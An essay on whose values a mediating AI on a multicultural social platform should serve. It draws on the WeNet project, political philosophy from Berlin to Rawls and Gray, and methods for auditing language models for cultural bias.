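# Whose values should a mediating AI serve on a multicultural social platform?

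## What a mediating AI does and where values enter it

A mediating AI is software that shapes interaction between people by matching, ranking, moderating, translating, rewriting or judging what they say. Large social platforms run several such programs at once. A recommender picks the posts a user sees, a classifier removes some posts, and a translation model translates others. When users come from different cultures, each of these operations favours some people's values over others', often without anyone having decided that it should. Deciding whose values the software should serve involves both engineering and moral and political philosophy.

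WeNet, a European research project, faced this question with Ask4Help, a chat app through which university students could put questions to strangers. The planners expected requests about cooking together or preparing for exams, but students also asked, "Do you sometimes doubt religion?" *How platform power undermines diversity-oriented innovation* (Helm, 2024), an account by the researcher who ran the project's ethics work, explains why this caused worry. The question looked uncontroversial for a student in a liberal society such as Great Britain, but it might be dangerous for an Indian user in a conservative family if the software matched it with the wrong person. The team foresaw this danger, but Helm reports no actual harm, and the two chat pilots described below did not include India. It is still a good test case because the risk of the same question depends on who reads it, and the software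 helps choose the reader.

### WeNet and its participants

The WeNet project ran from January 2019 to June 2023 with EU funding and a consortium of 15 institutions, according to its project page at IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen. It was meant to connect people who could help each other because they differed, whereas commercial platforms tend to connect people who resemble each other. *Towards Open Diversity-Aware Social Interactions* (Michael, Bison and colleagues, 2025) lists student participants from institutions in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom.

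Participation shrank at each stage. The project administered surveys to more than 40,000 students. A four-week study that combined phone sensors with repeated short questionnaires covered 782 students in the eight countries (*Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, 2026). The first chat pilot, in March 2021, had 195 participants in Denmark, Italy, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom (De Götzen, Kun and colleagues, *Mediating social interaction through a chatbot*, 2022). A later pilot that year, in the same five countries, had 156 people in its final dataset (Giunchiglia, Bison and colleagues, *A worldwide diversity chat application pilot on interactions and social practices*, 2022). Helm mentions "a few dozen" chat users, which fits the numbers at each site better than the totals.

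The participants were students, and most of the chat users were paid. Sampling eight countries does not make the data representative of eight cultures. India's sample was especially small. The DataScientia Foundation, which catalogues the data, lists 6,598 people involved at the Indian site and 20 selected participants. WeNet is more useful for showing where value choices arise than what any population thinks about them.

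### Six functions, six choices

The AI's first task is matching, which means choosing who receives a question. *Diversity by Design* (Helm, Michael and Schelenz, 2021) describes how the early chat app asked users whether they wanted to reach people "similar" to them or "different". The later 2021 pilot let askers request people with similar or different beliefs, people socially close or distant, and people physically nearby. A doubter who picks similar beliefs will probably find sympathy and little challenge, while picking different beliefs brings more exposure and more risk. Proximity is useful for borrowing a drill, but much less so for a sensitive question when the neighbour knows the asker's parents. *Exploring diversity perceptions in a community through a Q&A chatbot* (Kun, de Götzen and colleagues, 2022) reports that some users looked for people with the same niche interests, while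 others searched out of curiosity. Choosing a default setting therefore means weighing openness against safety for users who have not thought about it.

Ranking then puts the candidates in order. WeNet's platform deliberately mixed its rankings, and each community could choose which traits to mix and how far the mixing overrode a user's own preferences. A doubter who asked for like-minded readers might get some devout ones because the community valued contact across differences. This ranking trades off an individual's freedom to choose company against a collective interest in mixing, as a news feed does when it inserts posts from outside a user's circle.

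Suppose a devout reader takes the question as an insult to the faith and reports it. A moderation system then has to favor either reverence, by removing the question, or free inquiry, by leaving it up. Agreement on a rule does not settle the matter because, as Michael and colleagues point out, members who all accept a ban on hate speech may still disagree about what hate speech is.

Translation also involves value choices, though they are less obvious. WeNet researchers adapted the app so that Greek Cypriots and Turkish Cypriots could each write in their own language and have their messages translated automatically. People in both communities were interested, but the trial also revealed the risk that a mistranslation would offend the recipient. In the religion question, the software must choose a word for "doubt", and a language may have one word close to "wonder about" and another close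 to "lose faith in". A cautious choice is less likely to offend the reader but conveys the writer's meaning less faithfully.

WeNet did not rewrite messages. The closest tool that Helm and colleagues consider is a nudge asking users to revise a request. A rewriting model could instead turn the question into "What role does religion play in your life?" Fewer readers would object, but the change would favour civility over candour by removing the hint that the asker has doubts too, which may have been the whole reason for writing.

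A mediating AI judges conduct by comparing it with a standard. WeNet had a "norm engine", a program that checked actions against the rules in force. One sample rule barred members from asking the same person for support more than three times in a week. A program can check that rule by counting requests, but a rule such as "respect other members' beliefs" requires interpretation, and the project developed methods for learning what a norm means from a community's own interactions and feedback. In a mostly devout community, the learned meaning of respect would probably reflect devout members' views, so choosing whose understanding supplies the training data is a value choice.

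### Values, norms, preferences and practices

These cases involve several things that people commonly call "values". A value, in the strict sense, is a general standard by which people judge what is good or important, such as tradition, tolerance or independence. A norm is a rule of conduct in a particular community or situation, such as not questioning the faith in front of one's grandparents. A preference is what a person would choose from the options available on some occasion. It can conflict with the person's own values, as when someone who values patience keeps clicking on quarrels.

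Michael and colleagues treat norms as the direct application of a community's values. This is roughly right, but some norms are less closely tied to values. The limit of three requests a week mostly spares people annoyance, and a community may keep a rule because its powerful members benefit. One value can also support opposite norms. Care for a doubting relative may lead one family to talk frankly and another to stay tactfully silent.

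A social practice is a shared routine, such as eating together or driving. *The Theory, Practice, and Ethical Challenges of Designing a Diversity-Aware Platform* (Schelenz, Bison and colleagues, 2022) takes the concept from sociology and divides it into competence (the know-how), meaning (the beliefs, values, norms and emotions attached to the routine) and material (the objects, infrastructure and bodies involved). De Götzen and colleagues use the example of cooking, which one person approaches as an art and another as a chore. WeNet based its account of human difference on practices because they reveal more than age or gender does. But a common practice isn't necessarily one that people value or ought to value. Schelenz and colleagues raise the case of binge drinking, which is routine among many students. A system that promotes whatever users habitually do would promote binge drinking too.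 Software can easily detect practices and preferences by observing behaviour, but it has to infer values and norms, or someone has to ask users about them.

### Disagreement, pluralism and relativism

Debates about multicultural platforms often run together three claims that have different consequences for design.

A student in London and a father in Kerala may disagree about whether religious doubt is a suitable topic to discuss with strangers. Such disagreements are facts about people that surveys can measure, and better information sometimes reduces them.

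Value pluralism holds that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. If it is true, it matters even on a platform whose users agree about everything. Helm and colleagues consider a request that may need a safe space and conclude that the system may legitimately narrow the pool of respondents, though they grant that this discriminates against the people left out. Protection takes priority in that case, but some inclusion is still lost. A monist, who thinks that all values come down to one, such as well-being, would say that the right answer is whichever option best serves that value, and that choosing it sacrifices nothing else of value.

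Pluralists may still rank values, but WeNet's own publications are inconsistent about where inclusion ranks. Helm and two colleagues class it as an instrumental value, which weighs less than fundamental values such as autonomy, health and dignity. Michael and colleagues, a group that includes two of those three researchers, write that inclusiveness ought to be promoted for its own sake. A machine would settle some conflicts differently depending on which ranking it stored.

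Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint. Disagreement does not establish it, since people also disagree about questions that have one right answer. Pluralism does not imply it either, because a pluralist can think that family loyalty and freedom of conscience are both goods for everyone and that they sometimes conflict.

Relativism is a poor basis for tolerance because, if a culture's standard condemns doubters, relativism makes that condemnation true by that standard. It also doesn't settle which standard should govern when a message passes from one culture to another, which is the situation a mediating AI faces. A designer who knew exactly what every user believed would still have to decide which standard to apply.

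### Why neutral software is not available

The usual argument that an operator cannot avoid choosing values by building a neutral system goes back to a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which distinguishes three sources of bias in computer systems. They define bias as systematic and unfair discrimination against some people in favour of others. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology, including the need to turn human matters into something a computer can process. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected.

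WeNet had trouble at all three points. Helm writes that its survey questions on housing and transport were based on the life of a European student and confused students elsewhere. The technical difficulty was that a profile field requires a label, while Schelenz and colleagues discuss transgender people who reject every available one. Helm and colleagues likewise concede that their tools need rules general enough to formalise and outcomes clear enough to code. Problems also arose in use. During the pandemic lockdowns, an app planned around cooking and exams received questions about isolation and suicide. Researchers who discussed the same app with 14 Afghan refugee women in Germany found that the registration process and the commands were serious barriers.

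It is arguable whether each of these counts as bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, because their definition requires unfairness and a confusing survey question is not obviously unfair. Their scheme shows that good intentions at the design stage do not guarantee neutrality, but it does not prove that neutrality is impossible. That conclusion also requires the premise that mediation always involves choices about values.

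Even the setting that looks most neutral, with no profiles, no menus, and every question sent to members drawn at random, involves a choice of values. In the later 2021 pilot, a question closed once five answers had arrived or time ran out. If two members in a hundred would expose or punish someone who doubts religion, five random readers would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. With twenty readers, the figure is about 33 percent. Random selection treats all members alike as recipients, but a designer who chooses it accepts that risk on the asker's behalf for the sake of openness, and students from tolerant families bear almost none of it. Refusing to carry religious questions would remove the risk but silence the doubters. Michael and colleagues accept that their own platform also reflects particular values, describing it as the product of "a European,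 democratic, and liberal context".

Software that enforces one particular set of rules can still be impartial between users, just as a football referee can be impartial between teams. It can apply the same rule to a Hindu's doubts and a Christian's, and its operator can refrain from choosing rules in order to advance a creed. Users can also decide who should read their messages, as WeNet's askers partly could. These properties are worth having, and some of them are testable. For example, an auditor can swap the religion named in a message and check whether the outcome changes.

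Much of the reply holds, but it leaves open the respects in which people should be treated alike. As long as the British and the Indian asker have different family circumstances, no setting can give them both the same audience and the same risk, so choosing a setting means deciding how much danger to accept for more openness. Letting users choose helps, but designers still decide the options and defaults, and an asker can rarely tell which stranger is dangerous. The devout student who would rather not receive the question has a preference too. Anyone who calls a platform neutral therefore needs to say which parties it treats alike and in what respect. A platform might, for example, be neutral between Hindus and Christians in what it removes but still favour candour over caution in what it delivers.

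## Whose values the AI could serve, and the arguments for each answer

No setting is neutral in every respect, so whoever runs a mediating AI needs a standard and a justification that people who prefer another standard can at least follow. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists candidates for AI systems in general: average opinion, expert judgment, democratic consensus, fundamental rights, or the interests of the most vulnerable. For a social platform, seven answers cover most of the possibilities. Four name the people whose values count: the operator, each user, each community, or the majority. The other three each set a test for the rules: that they respect a universal minimum, that everyone could accept them, or that they keep the peace.

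Most of the philosophers who defend these answers had states in mind. A state can jail people and its citizens can rarely leave, so some of the arguments apply only loosely to a chat app.

### The operator's values

The company that runs a platform already chooses whose values its AI serves, and the simplest view is that it has every right to, because it built the service and is legally accountable for it, and because people who dislike the result can go elsewhere. The strongest defence of this view is legal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does. That is a reason to keep the government out of the choice, but it does not show that the company's values suit its users.

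Users also find it hard to leave a platform when their classmates stay. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts democratic lawmaking, which is at least in principle open and accountable, with AI developers' choices, in which the public has almost no say. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes the result with an economic model in which one party delegates work to another. In this model, a system can perform its task almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned, because it serves one group's goals at the expense of other people it affects. Publishing the company's principles does not solve this problem. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that none of crowdsourced judgments, human feedback or written constitutions for AI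 can make morally controversial outputs politically legitimate when reasonable people disagree.

An operator can reply that somebody has to set the defaults and take the blame for them. This is true, and all the other answers still leave the operator some role. But this argument gives more support to having the operator administer the AI's values than to having the operator supply them.

A cautious company following its own values would probably drop the question about religious doubt. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, observe that companies too often design AI for one "universal" context, in which it talks like a customer service representative. A matching system designed this way would keep the doubter safe but wouldn't find them anyone to talk to.

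### Each user's own values

Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) supplies the best argument for letting users decide. Berlin was a value pluralist who held that goods can conflict and that no common scale ranks them. He took this as a reason to protect an area in which each person chooses without interference. If he is right about the lack of a common scale, no expert can work out the correct mix of candour and safety for someone else.

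*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes steerable pluralism, an approach from AI research in which users or deployers pick a value perspective within safe limits. Its advantage is that developers no longer need a single target for everyone. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out a drawback: the approach replaces one target with many contested ones.

The political philosopher John Gray, who wrote a book on Berlin, thought that the conclusion does not follow from the premise. If there are many goods and no ranking among them, freedom of choice is only one good, and a community that values piety more makes no logical mistake. A defender of user control can answer that the settings leave room for piety, since a devout user can choose the strictest ones. This answer works for private devotion but less well for piety as a shared way of life, which no user can create by changing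 only their own settings.

A more practical difficulty with user control is that every message on a social platform has both a sender and a recipient. A system that respects both would deliver the question only to members whom the asker is willing to reach and who accept questions about religion. Suppose that in a community of 1,000, the asker is willing to reach 400 members and 300 members accept such questions. If the two choices are unrelated, about 120 readers remain, which is plenty. Devout members who don't want the question never see it. But someone who wants to expose doubters can also opt in, so user control protects members from offence much better than it protects the asker from danger.

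### Each community's values

Charles Taylor's essay *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) explains why individual settings might not be enough. Taylor argued that people form their identities partly through how others see them, so a society that ignores or demeans a culture can harm its members. Rules presented as blind to difference may express the dominant culture. His main example was Quebec, where laws restricted the language of commercial signs and limited who could attend English-language schools so that French would survive for future generations, which individual choices alone cannot guarantee.

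WeNet took a similar approach. Its platform let communities set their own norms. Michael and colleagues explain that it encouraged inclusiveness through incentives because communities might find outside guidelines paternalistic.

Even if each community's morality is right for that community, it doesn't follow that outsiders should leave it alone, as Bernard Williams showed in *Morality* (1972). Relativists start from the premise that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and conclude that no one should interfere in other societies. That rule is meant to apply to everyone, so it relies on the non-relative sense of "right" that the premise excludes. Anyone who favours community control therefore needs some other reason, such as the harm that Taylor describes.

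In a 1994 reply to Taylor, Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that recognising people as members of a group also brings a script for how a proper member behaves. A system that classified the doubter as "Hindu, India" and applied the usual norms would respect the culture but misjudge the person. Taylor's partial answer was that collective goals may limit privileges but never fundamental rights, so Quebec could regulate shop signs but could not suspend habeas corpus, the protection against unlawful detention. In these terms, being able to ask someone about religious doubt looks like a fundamental right, while asking in a devotional group looks more like a privilege. The distinction will not always be so clear, and it matters most to dissenters within the community.

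Community control gives the AI a clear standard within each community. For example, a devotional group bars the question, while a group of ex-believers welcomes it. But community control doesn't settle which standard applies to messages between communities.

### The majority's values

Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority rule is a respectful way to act together when people disagree about justice itself, because it gives each person's judgment equal weight and does not require anyone to pretend that the disagreement has gone away.

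A common worry about majority rule is that the majority may mistreat a minority. On a platform, the few users who face retaliation for religious doubt could lose every vote, even if nobody voting against them wishes them harm. Waldron replied that people also disagree about which rights minorities have, and that courts settle those disagreements by majority vote too, among judges. But his later article, *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), limits the argument to societies with working democratic institutions and a broad commitment to individual and minority rights. Few platforms have anything like an elected legislature, and their users have no common citizenship.

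A multicultural platform has no natural electorate. A rule could win 60 to 40 across the whole platform and lose 10 to 90 in the country where most of the risk falls. Whoever sets the boundaries of the electorate, usually the operator, therefore decides the outcome before anyone votes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that studying what people do or believe is not enough to find out what an AI ought to do, since people can be mistaken. A defender of majority rule may accept this and still hold that majorities have a better claim to decide than anyone else.

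How the majority would handle the religious-doubt question depends on who has joined. A mostly secular group of students would send it to everyone, and a mostly devout group would block it. Neither group would have much reason to think about the asker's family.

This makes majority rule more suitable for questions where the stakes are low and similar for everyone, such as how many requests a week count as pestering. Voting and averaging methods can soften its results, but they don't determine whose views should count.

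### A universal minimum

In a 2018 report for the United Nations, David Kaye, its special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed that platforms base their moderation on human rights law. Mark Zuckerberg had recently hoped for a process that "could more accurately reflect the values of the community in different places". Kaye answered that human rights law already provides such a process and the standards. He argued that company rules are vague and vary with the business model, and that national laws cannot supply common norms for users in many countries. Human rights standards, he argued, apply across borders and give companies that follow them firmer ground for resisting government demands to remove posts.

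Kaye proposes holding companies to the tests that bind states when they restrict speech. A rule must be clear enough for users to predict what it forbids, and the restriction must serve a legitimate aim. The restriction must also be necessary and proportionate, so a company should consider a warning or an age limit before deleting anything.

Douek (2019) recalls in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* that the idea was outside the mainstream before Kaye's report. Academics and civil society groups soon took it up. Douek later became a sympathetic critic and, in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), doubted how much guidance the law gives platforms in difficult cases. Part of the problem is that states wrote the law for states. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty here, permits limits on speech for five kinds of reason, which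 include "morals" but not profit, as *But Facebook's Not a Country* points out. The treaty also requires governments to ban certain hateful advocacy that US courts say the government may not ban, and this conflict leaves moderators without clear guidance, according to the Cato Institute's *International law hate speech online*.

Defenders reply that all law is indefinite until someone interprets it. Tech Policy Press' *The limits of international human rights law in content moderation* describes human rights law as a language and framework for working out answers, and notes that interpreters have already extended it, for example to strengthen LGBT rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has also interpreted the term "morals", which could otherwise seem to let any devout majority restrict speech. Its General Comment 34 (2011) states that limits based on morals must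 not derive from a single tradition, and that laws against showing disrespect for a religion generally violate the treaty.

Under this standard, the platform leaves the question up, however many readers it offends, and resists a blasphemy law as far as it can. It should also let the doubter stay anonymous. The United Nations report treats anonymity as the default because vulnerable users often depend on it for their physical safety, and WeNet's users could mark a question as sensitive and submit it anonymously. The law gives a fair amount of guidance on removing the question and protecting the doubter, but very little on which five people should receive it, since nobody has a human right to a particular reader.

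### The decolonial objection

One argument against treating human rights standards as universal is that a few countries did most to write them. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, while colonial powers still ruled most of Africa and parts of Asia. A year earlier, the American Anthropological Association had warned that such a declaration might contain only the values of Western Europe and America. Decolonial critics add that powerful states have long justified ruling others by claiming to bring them universal standards, and that a platform run from California may do the same on a smaller scale.

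In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, the detailed code of a particular culture, and "thin" principles that many cultures supposedly share. They argue that attempts to write thin principles into an AI bring in assumptions from the designers' own thick morality.

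Where an idea began does not determine whether it is sound, but this answer does little for people who had no say. A stronger answer is that people from outside the West helped to write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among its main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India helped to change "all men" to "all human beings". Anti-colonial states later won a right of peoples to self-determination, which became the first article of both main human rights treaties. The dispute over the declaration's article on religion was among Muslims as well as between Islam and the West. Saudi Arabia objected to the freedom to change one's religion, while Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended it by citing the Quran.

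Drawing on Joshua Cohen and Jack Donnelly, Gabriel argues instead that people can accept the same right for different reasons, and that philosophers have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. Regional bodies also develop human rights standards themselves. Tech Policy Press' *A Third World critique of the human rights-based approach to content moderation* notes that platforms are expected to build human rights into their processes under African human rights law.

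These answers work better for human rights than for the newer codes of AI ethics. In a survey of 84 such codes that Gabriel cites, private companies had produced the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were under-represented.

They also don't settle who applies the standard. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, argues that the human rights approach appears to empower the public but hands power to corporate technocrats, who apply principles they imagine to be objective and global. Participants in Kaye's consultations complained that companies barely engaged with users and civil society in the global South, and the United Nations report warns that automated moderation based on the understandings of a company's home country may seriously discriminate elsewhere.

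The objection is therefore strongest against a company's claim that its own interpretation of a right is universal. It is a weaker reason to drop the minimum, because the operator or whoever dominates locally would then decide, and a doubter in Kerala has little reason to prefer either to the minimum.

### Principles that all could accept

John Rawls began *Political Liberalism* (1993) by observing that free people who reason well still arrive at different religions and philosophies. They can't expect to agree on how to live, but they may agree on principles for a limited subject such as the constitution, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. A Christian may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, a Muslim because the Quran rejects compulsion in religion, and an atheist because the state should not judge beliefs.

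Gabriel argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not persuade everyone else with evidence and argument, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on them. He says the task is to find fair principles. One method he considers is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society.

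*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group with a task. Participants who did not know their own position in the group favoured helping the worst-off member more often than those who did. They were also more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. This is encouraging, but the veil in these studies hid people's advantages, and it would be much harder to hide their religion from them.

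The meaning of shared principles is as open to dispute as that of a shared ban on hate speech. The survey of 84 codes found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but interpreted them in substantially different ways. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train AI. In the religious-doubt question, respect similarly conflicts with free inquiry.

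Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, respond by focusing on the process that produces the principles rather than on the principles themselves. They argue that aligning AI with its user's intentions, or making it "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and ignores the need to justify the system to everyone it affects. Principles from a fair process can meet that need and vary with context. On a platform, a fair process has to consider both the asker's claim to an answer and to safety, and the devout reader's claim to be warned before meeting a challenge to the faith.

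*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues, proposes that AI systems use shortcuts to approximate the agreement that the parties would reach, because hearing everyone takes a lot of time and effort. The shortcuts save time, but the result has less legitimacy than a real agreement because the parties never agreed to it.

Rawls's "all" is also limited to people who are willing to live with others on fair terms, which excludes a reader who wants doubters punished. That seems defensible, since the process rejects the reader's demand and not the reader, but it means this answer includes a moral minimum.

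The likely result for the religious-doubt question is a compromise. The platform would keep the asker anonymous, label the topic, send the question only to people who have agreed to receive such questions, and not remove it just because someone takes offence.

### A workable peace without shared principles

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray argued that Rawls asked for too much agreement, because people disagree about justice as deeply as about religion and liberal principles themselves conflict. He thought people could instead reach a modus vivendi, a settlement that lets different ways of life coexist because each side prefers it to fighting. Nobody has to think the settlement is the best arrangement or accept it for moral reasons.

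The closest counterpart in AI research is the appropriateness view of Leibo and colleagues, who set out its design in a 2025 paper. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one ethics. They argue that societies hold together because courts, conventions and habits of compromise keep disagreements from becoming violent. In their view, an AI should therefore learn what is appropriate in each setting, as people do when they behave differently at work and at home. They recommend giving the system more context, letting communities shape its norms, updating those norms through approval and disapproval, and dividing authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

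A platform does not need to settle whether everyone would eventually agree, because its AI has to decide now who should receive the question about doubt.

Rawls thought a mere truce was unstable. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should uphold the true faith, so each tolerated the other only while it was too weak to impose its own. On a platform, the truce might break down when one group becomes large enough to get the other's posts removed through mass reporting. Gray could reply that a settlement can be renegotiated when power shifts. Rawls also allowed that a truce may last long enough for people to value its terms for their own sake.

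Fairness is a more serious problem than stability. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that social stability can come from coercion, the self-interest of the powerful or inertia, and, in their earlier paper, that people once considered the conduct slavery required appropriate. In the 2025 paper, they answer the charge of relativism by pointing to the mechanisms that prevent conflict, which researchers can study rigorously whatever the local norms are. That shows why not every arrangement is acceptable, since some collapse, but it doesn't rule out an injustice that is stable.

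Gray gave a better answer by adding a minimum. Some evils, such as torture and genocide, prevent people from living well in almost any way of life, and Gray treated human rights as terms of peace that guard against them. The 2025 paper likewise accepts widely held condemnations of extreme acts, though as human constructions rather than timeless truths. With this minimum, a workable peace conflicts less with human rights than it first appears to. The remaining dispute is mostly about why the minimum binds people, which a moderator can often leave unresolved.

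For the religious-doubt question, a truce might mean separate rooms. Doubters would keep their questions out of devotional threads, and devout members would not enter the doubters' room to report them. This could work well between two large groups that can each make trouble for the other. But a lone doubter has nothing to bargain with and needs more protection than a truce offers.

### Combining the answers

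These answers conflict only if one of them has to apply to everything. Gabriel notes that moral principles are often nested. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm someone else. A platform can nest its principles in the same way, with the most urgent check first.

The universal minimum covers threats to safety. If a reader threatens to tell the asker's family, the platform acts, whatever the local community or the majority thinks of doubters. In shared spaces, such as a group's public board, the community sets the rules within that minimum, ideally by a process that all its members could accept. It can vote on matters of convenience. In private feeds and inboxes, users decide what they see and who can reach them. Communities that have not agreed on anything better can rely on a truce. The operator runs the platform's systems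 and chooses the defaults, and should explain both to users.

People with quite different theories have proposed something close to this. The United Nations report encourages closed groups that users moderate themselves, as long as their rules respect basic human rights, because these groups give vulnerable people room to test unpopular ideas. Leibo and colleagues describe a general model whose provider maintains basic safety guardrails while developers adapt it to particular settings.

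Under this arrangement, someone still has to make choices that depend on values, such as whether a question sent to five strangers is a private message or a public post, and whether a devout parent who sees doubt as a grave danger to a child's soul is reporting a threat to safety. The arrangement does not count the parent's report as a safety threat, which is a substantive judgment that the parent has not accepted. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* takes the stronger position that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with many stakeholders. If that is right, dividing authority reduces the number of decisions that one standard has to settle for everyone, but that standard still has to settle the safety rules.

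| Whose values | Main argument | Main difficulty | The religious-doubt question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's | It built the service and answers for it | Users have little say and may find it hard to leave | Probably dropped as too sensitive |
| Each user's own | Nobody else can weigh conflicting goods for a person | Messages affect two people, and hostile readers can opt in | Goes to readers whom the asker accepts and who accept the topic |
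| Each community's | Ignoring a culture harms its members | Dissenters may suffer, and messages cross communities | Barred in some groups and welcome in others |
| The majority's | Each person's judgment counts equally | Those at risk can lose every vote, and the electorate is arbitrary | Depends on who has joined |
| A universal minimum | It protects users across borders, even against governments | Hard cases need interpreters, and companies often fill that role | Stays up, with anonymity, but the choice of readers remains open |
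| Principles all could accept | Nobody's whole worldview is imposed on others | People agree on words and differ on cases | Anonymous, labelled and sent to willing readers |
| A workable peace | Coexistence does not require moral agreement | A stable settlement can be unjust | Kept in a separate room under a truce |

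## Finding out whose norms a system already carries

An operator can divide authority among users, communities and a common minimum and still run software that favors the same norms in every case. Many mediating AIs now rely on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and then on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers audit these models to find out whose norms they favor. They give a model the same case several times, change only the user's background, and see whether the output changes.

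Most published audits test chatbots that answer questions or give advice, not models that match strangers or remove posts, so their methods apply to social platforms better than their numerical results do.

### Running an audit

An audit starts with one decision the software makes, such as whether a moderation model removes the religious-doubt question more often when the writer is Indian. Asking whether the model is "Western" is too vague to test. The values a model expresses can also change with its role. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models 224 short scenarios in which the model advised someone, acted as an agent, chose on a person's behalf or judged somebody else's conduct. Some models expressed much the same values in every role, while others shifted more than five times as much. A model that gives tolerant advice may therefore be a strict moderator.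 Other parts of a platform need their own tests, since a feed ranked by engagement favours some values whatever its language model does, and AI writing suggestions can change how users express themselves.

The auditor then varies only the user's culture or language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used four versions of each prompt: English with no country, the local language with no country, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with that sentence. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of language, because the stated country stays the same. Swapping first names is riskier, because a name can also signal religion, caste or class.

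The next step is to repeat and reword the prompts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and small changes in wording can affect the answers more than chance does. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) found that models' answers to survey questions changed with how tightly the question restricted the reply and with the order of the options.

The order of the options can also distort a whole test. In the scenarios by Didenko and colleagues, the option that counted towards a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 cases they could classify, so a model that merely preferred second options would have scored high. Swapping the order in half of the runs prevents this.

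The auditor also needs a human benchmark to learn whose norms the model shares. Most researchers use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. But it measures opinions, not how people would decide cases as moderators. A platform could get a closer benchmark by asking members of the communities concerned to decide the same cases as the model.

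Finally, the difference has to be too large to attribute to chance. Suppose the moderation model removes 12 of 100 versions of the religious-doubt question when the profile lists India and 9 of 100 when it lists Britain. The gap is three percentage points, but its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is about 4.3 points. With 2,000 versions for each country and the same removal rates, the standard error falls to about one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

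### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

In April 2026, Jeripity Venkata published an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the prompts, people from ten countries asked about ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to leave a degree their parents had chosen or see a therapist against their family's wishes. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Venkata then subtracted each country's benchmark score, taken from the World Values Survey.

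On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. By model, it was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The largest gaps concerned marriage and women's careers. On whether to challenge a manager, the models recommended slightly more deference than the benchmark implied.

Japan was the only country with a gap in the other direction, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models having learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, while surveys show a secular society that accepts divorce.

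These figures depend heavily on the judges. Their scores correlated at only 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Averaging over 840 replies reduces random disagreement but not a bias that both judges share, and no human raters checked the scores. The judges also knew each asker's country, so a judge with a stereotyped picture of Japan could have read it into the reply. Each dilemma had only one wording, translated into the other languages with Google Translate.

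The benchmark is a bigger problem because it uses a single survey question to represent each dilemma, and some questions are only loosely related to their dilemmas. For example, it uses a question about the importance of religion to measure attitudes to therapy, but someone who cares little about religion may still be ashamed to see a therapist.

Several of the audit's item numbers also don't match the World Values Survey questionnaire. The audit uses Q45 for the arranged-marriage dilemma and describes it as a question about divorce, but Q45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad. The divorce item is Q185, according to the variable list in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a public catalogue entry for the Japanese data. The item the audit uses for gender roles is about confidence in universities, and the one it uses for authority is about confidence in the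 government.

This looks like more than a misprint. The audit gives Japan the most individualist score possible on Q45, and according to IHSN, 81 percent of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing. In the same set of scores, Americans are at 2.10 and Indians at 2.39. Advice that matched this benchmark perfectly would therefore favour arranged marriage slightly more for Americans than for Indians.

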